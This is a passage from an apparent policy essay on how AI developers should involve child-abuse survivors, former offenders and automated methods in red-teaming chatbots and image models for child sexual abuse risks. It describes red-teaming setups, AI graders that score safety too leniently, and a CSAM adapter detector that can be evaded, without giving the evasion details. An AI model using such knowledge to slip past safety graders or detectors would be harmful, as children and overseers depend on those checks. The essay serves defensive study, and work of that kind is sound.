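| Reviewing scenarios | Reads planned tests and corrects what rings false | Written descriptions of abusive behaviour, which the team can summarise first |
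| Grading text | Judges selected replies, for example to a child who hints at abuse | Real outputs, but a colleague can read them beforehand and remove the worst |
| Probing the system | Plays a part and follows the conversation wherever it goes | Unpredictable outputs, perhaps in a situation close to the survivor's own past |

Most of what only survivors know is useful in the first three roles. In grading, they could also check the grading software many teams rely on. Holden reports a small example from Sachiko Kita, who runs a trauma institute in Japan and built an AI tool to classify how far survivors had recovered. On transcripts from 17 survivors, its classifications rarely matched those of trained interviewers. When someone described overwhelming distress at length and ended with one hopeful sentence, the tool tended to classify them as hopeful. Grading software with the same weakness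 could pass a chatbot that responds to a desperate person by praising their positive attitude.

Probing is harder to justify because it brings the most exposure and much of the skill lies in knowing how models fail, which surviving abuse doesn't teach. The case for having survivors look at images is even weaker, because spotting a prohibited image rarely depends on having lived through abuse. A sensible default would be to invite survivors into the other three roles and offer probing only to those who ask for it and have some testing experience.

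### Trauma and choice

The obvious objection to recruiting survivors is that the work could bring back their trauma. Prakash and colleagues left actual abuse situations and longer conversations out of their study because of this risk, although these would have been more realistic. How far past trauma raises the risk is a clinical question, and the answer surely varies from person to person.

The reply is that adults can weigh this risk for themselves, and that a rule against all survivors would again take a decision about their lives out of their hands. Ballin and colleagues cite as an example a 2019 paper on whether police should tell adults about abuse images they don't know exist. The paper concluded on theoretical grounds that the potential harm of telling them outweighed the benefit. No survivors took part, and the paper called for research that would ask them. Kelly Humphries, a survivor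 and former police officer who co-wrote the Monash report, found that some survivors want to be informed and involved and others don't. Neither inviting every survivor nor excluding them all would suit both groups.

Some evidence suggests that organised involvement can benefit survivors. In 2023 the Marie Collins Foundation, a UK charity, set up a Lived Experience Group for survivors of child sexual abuse involving technology. An evaluation in October 2025 drew on documents, in-depth conversations with current members, former members and leaders, and focus groups with staff, trustees and outside professionals. According to the foundation's *MCF Lived Experience Group Evaluation*, members gained confidence, skills, a sense of purpose and a community. They found it hard to revisit trauma, but the evaluators concluded that the benefits outweighed the difficulties. The foundation offers regular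 check-ins and wellbeing days, and prepares and debriefs members for each project.

Including former members was a good decision, since people whom the work has hurt are more likely to leave. But the foundation's summary doesn't include the number of participants or any measurements of their health, and the foundation has an interest in a good result. Salter and Woodlock also interviewed members of two groups of CSAM survivors who campaign publicly, and grouped what they heard under healing, empowerment, hope and activism. These were established advocates, who had presumably done well in the role. More importantly, speaking in Parliament or helping to train police is very different from reading a chatbot's attempts at grooming. The evidence supports giving survivors an advisory role with proper support, but little of it applies to probing.

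The argument from choice works only if consent is specific. Before agreeing, a survivor should know the worst content they are likely to see, who will read their comments, and whether any former offenders will be on the team. They should be able to accept one task and refuse another, and to stop in the middle of a session without giving a reason or losing the day's pay, which is difficult if the company pays by the item. A comment that has already changed the grading criteria is hard to take back, so the company should decide in advance what will happen to recordings and notes when someone leaves.

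### Pay and influence

Another danger is tokenism, where a company invites a survivor to one meeting, thanks them in a press release and changes nothing. Members of the Marie Collins group have more influence. They help set the group's direction in quarterly reviews and annual strategy days, and they choose which projects to join. A frontline justice professional told the evaluators that everything the group had said went into one project and changed how officers are trained. An AI developer could give survivors similar influence by keeping the same panel through several model releases and telling members which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

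Pay is a fair indication of whether a company regards survivors as experts. Ballin and colleagues want research projects to pay participants for their expertise, and point out that taking part is emotional and intellectual labour even when the project is well run. Prakash and colleagues paid survivors $3.50 for the main survey, or $14 an hour, in line with the recruitment platform's recommendation. Cha and colleagues gave practitioners a $75 gift card for an interview of 50 to 60 minutes. The tasks differed, but both groups judged chatbot answers from experience, and the survivors earned about a fifth as much per hour. A developer that pays a retired detective a consultant's fee should offer the same to a survivor in a comparable role. A fixed fee is better than a bonus for reading worse material, because the bonus would put pressure on those who most need the money.

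Survivors should give advice in return, and they needn't share their story. Ballin and colleagues cite research suggesting that people become more trusting and more interested when researchers ask them about matters of public importance instead of their personal trauma. It is better to ask a survivor "What should a chatbot do when a child says this?" than "What happened to you?", and the developer also needs the answer to the first question.

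### Whose experience counts

One survivor can't speak for all of them, so a developer that consults only one well-known campaigner will learn mainly about one kind of case. In the study by Prakash and colleagues, three or four survivors rated each answer, and their agreement was poor. Abuse by a parent, by a stranger online and by a classmate with a nudifying app may have little in common for the victim. Boys' experiences may also differ from girls'. Protect Children, a Finnish organisation, found distinct patterns of abuse and disclosure in the accounts of 1,431 male survivors.

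A varied panel helps but is hard to assemble. The Marie Collins evaluation recommended broader representation, more involvement of younger survivors, secure funding, and systematic feedback from outside partners. Younger adults matter particularly for AI testing because they grew up with smartphones, and some grew up with chatbots. Even a varied panel includes only people willing to join, which probably excludes most survivors who have never told anybody about their abuse. An anonymous survey can reach some of them, as the Monash researchers' survey did.

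When panel members disagree, the team shouldn't simply average their scores. If eight people find a reply comforting and two say it would have frightened them into silence, the average will be high, but the two may have found the failure the panel was meant to catch. The team could ask those two what was wrong and see whether a different wording works for all ten.

### The right not to disclose

Many people on existing red teams are probably survivors. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse, a public inquiry for England and Wales, cites estimates that 1 in 6 girls and 1 in 20 boys are sexually abused before the age of 16. At those rates, a team of 20 women and 20 men would include about four survivors. Protect Children puts the figure for boys at 1 in 7, which would raise the total to about six. Companies therefore probably already face the question of how to treat survivors on their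 red teams, even if they never set out to recruit them.

Survivors do not owe an employer an explanation of their history. Humphries has chosen to speak publicly as a survivor, but a colleague with the same history may have equally good reasons to keep it private. Every tester should therefore be able to get support, such as breaks, counselling and the option to decline a topic, without giving a reason, so that asking for it reveals nothing about their past. Health screening needs care because it can reveal the same information indirectly. The team should also avoid asking anyone in a meeting for "the survivors' view", even someone who has disclosed their history, because they may have told only one colleague.

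Applying for a role reserved for survivors reveals that the applicant is one. To limit this disclosure, a survivors' organisation could do the recruiting and tell the company only that a person is eligible. Panel members could work under pseudonyms, with their real names known only to the organisation that pays them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection similarly says that online services must not require survivors to identify themselves when they report content that may revictimise them.

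Secrecy can also protect survivors' physical safety. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined thousands of conversations among offenders about three women whose childhood abuse appears in some of the most widely circulated CSAM online, and found that some offenders were looking for the women's personal details. AI companies often thank outside testers by name when they release a model. That credit could help a stalker find a survivor of recorded abuse, so the company should leave the survivor's name out unless they ask to be credited.

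## The case for and against former offenders

People who favour recruiting former offenders want to learn what an offender wanted, which options he considered and why he dropped some of them. Survivors saw what he did, but only he knew his reasoning. Investigators can infer part of it from messages and devices, but abandoned plans rarely leave evidence. Supporters can also point out that former hackers have worked in computer security, former extremists in counter-extremism and former gang members in gang work.

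The offence matters a great deal. Hiring a former hacker to test for cyberattacks is fairly ordinary, but hiring a former child abuser to test for grooming would alarm most people, including many who believe in rehabilitation.

### What former offenders know

The best reason to consult former offenders is that they can explain their decisions. Suppose an image service shows a warning whenever it refuses a request for sexual images of children. Its engineers can count the users who leave, but they can't tell how many of them gave up and how many went to another product. A man who once looked for abuse material and then stopped may be able to say why one warning frightened him and why he ignored another.

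A former offender may also recognise the excuses that other offenders make. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* cites research suggesting that people who view such material tend to play down the harm rather than openly approve of abuse. A chatbot that agrees with one of these excuses has failed, even if a filter would catch nothing in its reply. Someone who once relied on the excuse may notice this sooner than a colleague who has never heard it.

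Former offenders could also help test how a chatbot responds to people who want to avoid offending. Some people troubled by their sexual thoughts about children will probably tell a chatbot before they tell a person. A bare refusal could discourage them from seeking help, as it can discourage children. Someone who has been through treatment could judge whether the reply would have led him to a helpline, although a clinician who treats such people could probably judge this too.

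The idea that a tester's background matters is widely accepted. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that effective red teaming depends on testers' lived experience, expertise and identities, and gives the example of testers who adopt the perspective of white supremacists to see whether a model will produce racist content. A former white supremacist would already know that perspective. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that companies need people "with different backgrounds to try things from different angles". But he was talking about a public hacking event, which is very different from recruiting people because of their crimes.

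Offenders' knowledge also has gaps. Someone who abused a child he knew may have no idea how a gang extorts teenagers online. His knowledge will also go out of date, as a retired detective's does. A company that recruits people with convictions will mostly meet offenders who were caught.

Former offenders' accounts may also be wrong. Pete Simi, a researcher who has interviewed former extremists more than 100 times, told Life After Hate, a US nonprofit that helps people leave hate groups, that "autobiographies are notoriously inaccurate". He thinks this is especially likely early on, while people are still trying to make sense of their lives. He worries that inaccurate accounts will lead to interventions that "get it wrong", and a red team's test plan based on such accounts could have the same problem. A person who played down the harm of sexually abusing children while offending may also still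 do so when he describes it. An investigator who knows many cases should therefore check what any one former offender says.

### Hackers

Kevin Mitnick, probably the best-known example, spent nearly five years in US custody for computer crimes and later ran a security consultancy. Companies authorized and paid him to break into their systems, which was much the same activity that had put him in prison.

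This precedent transfers poorly to child abuse because an attack on a network becomes a legitimate test when the network's owner allows it, but no company can give permission to abuse a child. Outside narrow exceptions such as the one the UK is creating, companies also cannot authorise a tester to produce CSAM.

Security firms also do not need to rely on people with convictions, because anyone can learn to attack computers through courses, competitions and practice systems. There is no lawful way to learn by experience how to abuse a child, so former offenders' knowledge is harder to replace. That is a good reason to obtain it, though not necessarily by employing them.

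### Former extremists

Counter-extremism offers the most evidence. Former extremists, known as "formers", have become common in prevention programmes since 2011. *Standards for Employing Formers in P/CVE* (Clubb, Sengfelder and colleagues, 2024) lists mentoring, public speaking, research, consulting and intelligence among their roles in preventing and countering violent extremism (P/CVE). Formers were originally assumed to be more credible than other messengers.

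The use of former extremists to prevent extremism has had disappointing results. *The Ethics of Using Formers to Prevent and Counter Violent Extremism* (Papatheodorou, 2023) reviews the evidence and rejects the assumption that experience amounts to expertise. One German evaluation of seminars by a former right-wing extremist involved more than 500 school students. About 80% of those asked thought they had learned something, but the seminars had no measurable effect on extremist attitudes or delinquency. In a UK survey of 2,082 adults, describing the messenger as a former far-right extremist did not change his credibility with the general public.

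A Danish experiment had better results. Students who watched a short monologue and joined a discussion led by a former extremist were better at recognising recruitment tactics, although they became less politically tolerant. Papatheodorou objects that the experiment cannot show whether the former extremist made the difference, because nobody ran the same session with a leader without an extremist past. An AI developer that only counted failures before and after hiring a former offender would face the same problem.

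Clubb and Galloway (2024), in *Are "Former" Extremists Credible Messengers in P/CVE?*, reply that most of the critical research concerns public-facing work. They argue that former extremists are useful to other professionals in mixed teams because they know how extremist groups work from the inside, and that critics dismiss interviews in which practitioners describe this value. The reply is partly persuasive for red teaming, which doesn't involve persuading students. But excluding the classroom studies also excludes the encouraging Danish result, and the remaining evidence is mainly the opinions of people who already work with formers. Malet, Galloway and colleagues (2025), in *Insider perspectives*, acknowledge that few studies have assessed what formers add.

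Experts who have worked with former extremists ("formers") also have reservations about involving them. For *On the Role of Formers in Violent Extremism Tertiary Prevention Programs* (2025), published in the Journal for Deradicalization, Megan McBride, Jessica Stern and Wilson Spurrell convened 12 US experts for a day in June 2023, all with some experience of working with formers. The experts discussed how programmes use, supervise and protect formers, and raised issues about their effectiveness and the ethics of involving them. They supported the practice only with heavy reservations about formers' qualifications, training and the scope of their work. The accompanying literature review found minimal support for the practice and several ethical problems that the field had not fully addressed.

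The workshop had only twelve participants, all from one country, and it measured their opinions rather than results. Their caution still deserves some weight, because people who have chosen to work with former offenders might be expected to favour the practice.

Clubb and colleagues describe what careful employment would involve. They surveyed 46 people with at least three years' experience in or with programmes that involved formers, refined the proposals in a second round, and then asked 27 participants at a New York workshop which ones should apply everywhere. Proposals became standards if at least 75% agreed, and the published list has 44. Under these standards, employers should start formers on a trial basis, place them in teams with people who have no extremist past, and involve them in planning as well as delivery. Supervisors should check that formers' work benefits clients and does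 no harm, and employers should consider whether a task could retraumatise the former. A two-year wait after leaving extremism became a suggested guideline rather than a standard.

Most of these standards would suit an AI company. One would be hard to meet for a developer hiring its first former offender, because it requires employers to explain how a role has affected other formers who have done it.

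### What Galloway wants from employers

Brad Galloway left a right-wing extremist movement, studied criminology and now does research and helps others leave. He supports involving former extremists but acknowledges the risks to them. In *The Ethics of Engaging Former Extremists to Counter Violent Extremism Online*, based on a talk he gave in March 2019, he describes people who moved into media or academic work soon after leaving and suffered further trauma because they had not had time to deal with their past. Some returned to drink, drugs or violence, though not necessarily to extremism. Those who stay longer risk burnout. He thinks some former extremists may not be suited to any intervention work.

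Galloway also objects to a permanent label, and wants employers to see him as "a person with a future, not just a past". He acknowledges that some people build a positive identity on being a former. But his objection is a problem for a red team that recruits someone because of an offence, since the offence remains the company's reason for employing them however good they become at testing.

One of his suggestions is close to AI work. He thinks former extremists could help develop the technical tools that support online interventions, so that these meet the needs of the people they are for. A former extremist could do this by commenting on a design, without contacting anyone at risk or trying to make a model produce propaganda.

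### Former gang members

In gang work, a criminal past can help someone gain trust. The St Giles Trust, a London charity, employs people with convictions or gang backgrounds to work with young people. One of its practitioners, whom *Grassroots community actors leading the way* calls Peter, says this shared background is valuable when staff first try to establish trust. People leaving extremism who were interviewed for *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?* would have liked a former extremist as a mentor, someone who understood without a long explanation. The article also cites research that found a shared past was not enough by itself.

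Violence interruption programmes go further and send workers, many of them former gang members, to mediate disputes before anyone gets shot. Evaluations have had mixed results. In Baltimore, Daniel Webster's team at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2012 that gun violence had fallen in some neighbourhoods with the Safe Streets programme, but homicides had risen in one. These evaluations compare places with and without a programme, so they can't separate the effect of a worker's past from that of training, local knowledge or having someone there.

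Even if the programmes work, they give little support for recruiting former offenders to red teams. A former gang member may be able to intervene in a tense situation because the people involved know him. Testers don't need that kind of personal connection to find a language model's faults. The precedent would be much more relevant if developers wanted to persuade other offenders to seek help.

### Interviews with offenders

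Criminologists have long learned from offenders without hiring them to demonstrate their crimes. For *Burglars on the Job* (1994), Richard Wright and Scott Decker interviewed 105 active burglars in St. Louis and took many of them back to places they had recently burgled, where the burglars explained their choices. The researchers employed a former offender who helped introduce them to the burglars. Because they found burglars on the street rather than in prison, they reached some whom the police had not caught.

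Research on child sexual abuse also offers a direct precedent. In a 1995 study by Michele Elliott, Kevin Browne and Jennifer Kilcoyne, 91 people who had sexually abused children described how they chose and approached their victims, and suggested how to prevent abuse. Child-protection workers could use the results without working alongside any of the offenders.

Even Papatheodorou, who opposes giving former extremists expert roles on the strength of their past, considers them valuable as research participants. Of all the precedents, interviewing is the most clearly relevant to an AI red team, which needs to know how offenders make decisions. It supports the view that offenders have useful knowledge but weakens the case for employing them.

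### The missing AI example

There appears to be no documented case of an AI red team recruiting someone because of an offending past, whether for hacking, fraud, extremism or sexual abuse. Such a person may well have taken part in testing without anyone recording it. Organisers of the large public test at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference didn't collect demographic data on participants, according to OPB's *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (2023), so nobody could say how many had a conviction. A company that had hired someone convicted of child sexual abuse would also have obvious reasons to keep quiet. Nobody has published results that would show whether recruiting former offenders helps.

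### Where the precedents stop applying

The offences differ in ways that matter more than the shared label "former offender".

| Past offence | Could the work tempt someone back? | Typical restrictions after conviction | Harm if trust is misplaced | Colleagues who are victims or survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | Mostly if the job gives access to money or personal data | May limit financial work | Financial loss, sometimes ruinous | Some may have lost money to fraud |
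| Hacking | Yes, since the test resembles the crime | May limit computer use | Stolen data or damaged systems | Rarely an obstacle |
| Extremism | Possibly, through renewed contact with the ideology | Often include online monitoring | Propaganda, recruitment or violence | Members of groups the person once targeted may feel unsafe |
| Child sexual abuse | Yes, if the content resembles what the person once sought | Often limit devices, internet use and contact with children | Abuse of a child | Probably several on a large team |

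Former fraudsters are the easiest case. Someone who once ran investment scams could write realistic scam scenarios with invented customers and no real accounts, and the company could keep them away from its payment systems. Former hackers need closer supervision because the work uses the same skills as their offenses and may give them opportunities to reoffend, but companies already have contracts and isolated systems for such work.

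The evidence on whether former extremists relapse is mixed. Savoia, Stern and Testa (2024), in *Applying a Developmental Evaluation Approach to Address Community Safety and Health Challenges*, interviewed 17 former extremists who had been in prison or on probation, and several compared hate and radicalisation to an addiction. A job writing extremist messages all day could be a bad idea for such a person, much as bar work can be for a recovering alcoholic. But Savoia and colleagues also note that published reoffending rates for violent extremists are well below those for ordinary criminals, although definitive data do not exist. The probation officers they interviewed believed the opposite, so employers may overestimate the danger too.

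### Relapse and child sexual abuse

The concern about relapse is most serious for people who have sexually abused children or viewed abuse material. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains such offending with a model by the psychologist Michael Seto. In this model, a person may have a motive, such as a sexual interest in children, but whether he acts on it also depends on facilitators, such as poor self-control or alcohol, and on his situation, including access to victims and a lack of supervision. Treatment may help him manage the motive without removing it. A testing job would then change his situation by bringing him back to the subject and giving him an acceptable reason to work with it.

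According to the same article, AI-generated abuse material could weaken the inhibitions of people who have so far avoided offending, partly because it seems safe or harmless. In a 2022 survey it cites, people who used abuse material more often, or used more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. This association doesn't show which came first. The survey also covered people who sought out illegal material, while a red team would mostly use lawful proxies and, for grooming, text. Nobody seems to have studied whether reading such text at work, with a colleague watching, makes someone who has stopped offending more likely to reoffend.

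Reoffending rates are lower than many people assume. Seto, Karl Hanson and Kelly Babchishin combined earlier studies in 2011 and found that about 5% of men who had committed online sexual offences were caught committing another sexual offence during follow-ups of up to six years. The true rate must be higher, since police don't detect every offence. The finding is still good evidence against treating everyone with such a conviction as certain to reoffend.

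The low reoffending rate is weaker evidence that a testing job would be safe. The men in those studies were mostly living ordinary lives, often under orders to stay away from material that testers may see. A low rate under those conditions doesn't show what would happen if an employer removed one of the conditions. Since the harm would fall on a child who had no say in the decision, and the company has other ways to learn what a former offender knows, the uncertainty should count against hiring him to probe the model or grade its responses.

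Supervision creates a practical obstacle too. For three years after his release, Mitnick faced restrictions on using computers and the internet, and courts often impose such limits on people convicted of online child sexual offences. Some of these people cannot lawfully open a chatbot without approval. Savoia and colleagues found that US probation officers monitored former extremists' internet use, phones and social media, and that release conditions varied within and between districts. An employer would have to check each person's conditions, because two people with the same conviction may not be allowed to do the same work.

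Probation monitoring could also conflict with the job. Software that records a person's screen for a probation officer would record the company's confidential tests, and the officer might see a simulated grooming conversation with nothing to show that it wasn't real. Switching the software off for work would defeat its purpose. The company and the officer would need a written agreement before the first test, and the officer could reasonably refuse to make one.

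Supervision eventually ends, but that doesn't show that someone is ready for red-team work. Galloway distinguishes leaving an extremist group from giving up its ideas, and says that many people have only left. Similarly, someone who has stopped sexually abusing children may still be sexually interested in them. An employer can't tell with confidence from an interview whether a person's beliefs or sexual interests have changed, and a clean record since the offence shows only that the person hasn't been caught again.

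### Colleagues who are survivors

If a company hires someone who has sexually abused a child, any survivors already on the red team will have to work with a colleague whose past resembles their abuser's. Survivors who object may have to reveal their own abuse to explain why, and those who don't object may stop speaking in meetings or leave. The team would then lose the survivors' knowledge while gaining the offender's.

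If the company keeps a former offender's conviction secret, survivors cannot make an informed choice about working with that person. Announcing it to the whole office, however, could expose the recruit to harassment or violence. The company could tell only the immediate team, with the recruit's agreement, but a rumour would probably reach everyone else.

Some survivors would accept the arrangement. Restorative justice programmes already help willing survivors meet the person who harmed them or someone who committed a similar offence. But the survivor chooses the meeting, prepares for it with a trained facilitator and can go home afterwards, which is very different from sharing a daily video call with a former offender.

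Counter-extremism has more experience of this problem, but an employer could copy little of it. *Preventive campaigning* summarises a European meeting in June 2023 on campaigns that draw on the experiences of both terrorism survivors and former extremists. The organisers put survivors in one sub-group and former extremists in another with exit workers, who help people leave extremist movements. This let each group speak openly. A red team could likewise consult survivors and former offenders in separate projects.

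Papatheodorou cites research which found that former combatants in Northern Ireland helped to prevent renewed violence after the peace agreement, but that their involvement risked ignoring victims' wishes and rights. Critics complained that the process centred on perpetrators. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it paid a former child abuser for his expertise while asking survivors for free advice or not consulting them at all.

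### Rehabilitation and fairness

Someone who has served a sentence and stopped offending has a strong claim to ordinary work. *Disengagement and reintegration as psychosocial capacity-building after violent extremism* found that progress in therapy lasted better when people who had left extremism also had stability, recognition and a meaningful social role, such as employment. Savoia and colleagues' interviewees had trouble finding jobs even after training, partly because employers feared hiring anyone with a criminal record.

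Former offenders can find it particularly meaningful to help prevent the harm they used to cause. The work lets them make practical amends, and may reassure others who want to stop that they could have a decent life afterwards. A rule against employing anyone with any conviction would also be too broad, since it would exclude a woman convicted of benefit fraud 20 years ago from testing whether a chatbot recognises signs of grooming.

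But this argument supports employment in general, and it is stronger for jobs unrelated to the offence. A man with a conviction for viewing abuse material might rebuild his life as an accountant or a database engineer. If his income depends on recalling his offences, he has a financial reason to keep that identity, and perhaps to exaggerate what he knows. The standards that Clubb and colleagues collected include a rule that being a "former" should not be a career path in itself. Fairness may therefore require an AI company to consider him for other roles but still allow it to refuse him a red-team job.

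People with convictions have fewer choices of employer, so a company could easily give them the most distressing tests on the worst terms. Clubb and colleagues' standards call for pay that matches the role and for telling people in advance what they will receive. A bonus for disclosing more serious offences would probably make answers less reliable.

### Learning from offenders without hiring them

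Instead of putting a former offender on its red team, an AI developer can commission a researcher to interview people under research ethics rules, or consult people in treatment through their clinicians.

Before a research interview with a former offender, an ethics committee reviews the plan. The researcher then tells him what the study is for, that he can stop, and which disclosures cannot stay confidential, such as information about a child who is in danger now. The researcher asks about his past decisions, including what made him hesitate, which warning he ignored, and when he might have accepted help. He doesn't use the model or learn its weaknesses. Afterwards, the researcher removes anything that could identify someone or teach a method of abuse, and gives the red team a summary to use for scenarios or automated tests.

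This arrangement also keeps former offenders apart from survivors on the staff. It can draw on more people for the same money, so one person's unusual history doesn't shape the whole test plan. Investigators can also compare the accounts with their cases. But participants may lie in interviews, and people who are still abusing children are unlikely to volunteer if the researcher might have to report them. More of them may answer an anonymous survey, but then nobody can ask follow-up questions or check their answers.

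Consulting people through their clinicians protects them better. A clinician who knows a patient can judge whether a question is likely to set him back, explain it in terms he understands and stop if he becomes distressed. The clinician can also combine several patients' answers so that the company never learns who they are. However, a patient may agree because he thinks refusing will count against him, particularly if a court ordered the treatment. Someone not involved in his care should therefore ask for his consent, and his decision should not affect his treatment or release. The clinician may also misunderstand an answer or soften it before passing it to the red team.

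With both methods, the participant can't follow up on an unexpected reply as he could if he were at the keyboard. Nobody appears to have compared interviews with direct testing, so it is unknown how much this matters. A researcher can make up for some of the loss by showing participants a few harmless outputs, such as alternative warnings or replies to a man who is worried about his thoughts, and asking how they would once have responded. If participants keep pointing out problems that the red team has missed, the developer can arrange more interviews. The developer would need much stronger evidence before giving someone who has sexually abused children a place on the red team itself.

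## The case for using the knowledge without exposing more people

Interviewing offenders instead of employing them is one example of a wider approach. Its supporters want to give the red team the knowledge of investigators, survivors and others as documents, data and software, so that as few people as possible have to probe a system or read its output.

Kale and colleagues, who work at Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, list 15 open problems in preventing AI-generated abuse material, from choosing training data to maintaining a model after release. One is how exposure to such material affects red teamers, and how to minimise it. They say the harm to content moderators, police officers and data labellers is well documented, and conclude that red teaming needs methods that expose fewer people.

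The approach also makes better use of a specialist's time. An investigator who spends a day describing how extortion gangs work has supplied material for thousands of tests, which a program can rerun on every new model. Probing a chatbot for the same day may produce only a few dozen conversations, and the investigator has to read every reply. The approach also means that fewer people learn where the system is weak.

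### From one description to 500 tests

Suppose specialists write 20 short risk descriptions for a chatbot. Each sets out who the imagined user is, what he wants, how he might go about it and which replies would help him. A program turns each description into 500 scenarios by varying the language, the ages, the user's tone and the length of the conversation. One AI model then plays the user, the chatbot replies, and another model grades the conversation against the specialists' criteria. The team now has 10,000 graded conversations that no person has read.

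People then check a small share. If the grader marks 300 of 10,000 conversations as failures, they might read all 300 and a random 200 of the 9,700 passes, which cuts the number they read by 95%. Reading the passes shows the team what the grader missed, though a busy team will be tempted to skip them. Even with a sample of 200, if 1% of the passes are really failures, there is a 13% chance that the sample contains none of them.

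Automating only the prompts still exposes the people who grade the outputs. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) used a program to rewrite news captions as requests for gore, sexually explicit content and other harmful images, and to send them to five open image models. People had to judge 1,500 of the resulting images. They found harmful content in 89.2% of the results for gore and 47.6% of those for sexually explicit content.

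Automated grading could prevent a lot of distress, but the software needs careful checking. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four AI judges with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The AI judges systematically gave higher marks than the experts, and were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and somewhat unreliable on safety. A grader that scores safety too high will pass dangerous replies, and a team that reads only the replies marked as failures will not see them.

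Experts therefore have to label some conversations first, so that the team can measure how often the software agrees with their labels. The experts still have to read harmful material, but perhaps a few hundred conversations rather than many thousands. The team can reuse the labels until its criteria change.

### Simulated users in mental health

An evaluation of chatbots and mental health shows how this can work. In August 2026 Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed as difficult cases. Automated judges graded the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined and validated with more than 30 clinical experts.

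To make the simulated users realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. It checked the simulated users and the judges with several methods, including human labels. Because the users were simulated, no one in crisis had to receive a bad answer for Transluce to find it. Simulation also let Transluce test every model with the same user, which is impossible with real people.

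The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for three older ones. But recent models would still help with creative writing when details suggested it might be about the user's own suicide. Transluce identified this grey area during the evaluation, so a large automated test can reveal failures that weren't on its designers' original list.

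A child safety version would be harder to build. People in distress often want the chatbot to understand their problem, while offenders have good reason to disguise their intentions, so usage data will probably give a poorer picture of offenders. The work would also be harder to share. Transluce released its transcripts, user profiles and grading criteria for others to examine, but an evaluator that did the same with simulated child abusers would publish every reply that had helped them. Outside experts would have to check the work in private, and the public would have to trust them.

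This approach may require just as many experts at first. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open set of mental health tests that the company developed with more than 80 licensed specialists. Other developers can then run the tests without recruiting 80 specialists of their own.

### Testing image models without making images

Testing an image model directly is usually illegal as well as distressing. Two research groups have tried to test without the images. Both studied adapters, small files that specialise an image model in a subject or style. Most are made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). People share adapters on hosting sites, and offenders have trained some to produce CSAM.

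An image model starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a picture emerges. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) install an adapter, start this process without a prompt and record the model's internal activity, but never convert it into a picture. They repeat this with different noise and average the recordings. A classifier trained on adapters of known types then predicts which type the new one resembles.

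The method detected all 126 CSAM adapters in the study. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless adapters as CSAM for two of the three base models, and about 4% for the third. Authorised organisations kept the abuse data, and the researchers neither possessed nor generated any.

MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* reports "100 percent accuracy" in identifying the harmful adapters. The figure is correct but easy to misread because it leaves out false alarms. The samples were also small. One base model had only 18 harmful adapters, and a method that misses one in ten on average would still catch all 18 about 15% of the time. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't claim near-perfect detection in real use.

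The false alarms could create a lot of work. The hosting platform CivitAI has reported hundreds of thousands of new adapters in one month. At a 4% error rate, every 100,000 harmless adapters would produce about 4,000 false alarms, and someone would have to decide what to do about each one.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a method that analyses the numbers stored in an adapter without running the model. The researchers worked only with lawful proxies, mainly adapters trained on synthetic faces of children, young people or adults. Their classifier scored 0.993 at telling the three groups apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. It made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures.

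Nobody has to see abusive imagery to build or use this detector. But an adapter trained on innocent pictures of children isn't an abuse tool, and Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee the detector will work on adapters that combine children and sexual content. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector, and sensibly withheld the details.

Both methods would help a hosting site screen uploads, but they replace only a small part of red teaming because neither tests a finished product. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether anyone can assess a base model this way without an adapter to examine.

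For base models, researchers can still generate lawful proxy images. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with glasses that Redmiles described. After filtering, a user needed only a few more attempts to get the image than before. Nobody had to look at anything distressing to learn this. But Kale and colleagues think image models still need thorough human red teaming, because unusual prompts easily defeat the models' safeguards.

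### Learning from real misuse

Kale and colleagues warn that red-team prompts may not match offenders' behaviour. This applies to human testers too, but automation can make the problem worse. If a risk description is wrong, the program will produce 500 prompts that repeat the error. The chatbot may pass them all, and the large number of tests will make the result look reassuring.

AI companies can already see how people misuse their chatbots, so Kale and colleagues want them to share data on offenders' behaviour with outside evaluators before releasing a model. Kale and colleagues also recommend joint programmes such as the Technology Coalition's Lantern, through which companies share warning signals.

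A company's safety staff would first deal with the abusive account and make any report the law requires. They would then remove identifying details, compare the case with similar ones and describe the pattern, including what the user wanted, how the conversation developed and where the safeguards failed. The evaluator could write new scenarios from this description without reading the original messages.

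Anthropic has tried something similar with outside research partners. The partners wrote questions for a tool called Anthropic Insights, tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and revised them as needed. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the questions before the tool ran them on Claude users' conversations. A child-protection organisation could use the same arrangement to ask how people seek help with grooming. The organisation would depend on the company's goodwill, since the company could reject an awkward question on legal grounds. Anthropic says it didn't steer the partners' choices based on whether the findings would make it look good.

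Real misuse data includes only the misuse that a company noticed, and nothing from people who run open models on their own computers. The evaluator also avoids reading the original conversations only because the company's staff have read them. This is still an improvement if those staff would have read them anyway, but it is a reason to include the staff when a company reports how many people its testing exposes.

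### What written knowledge leaves out

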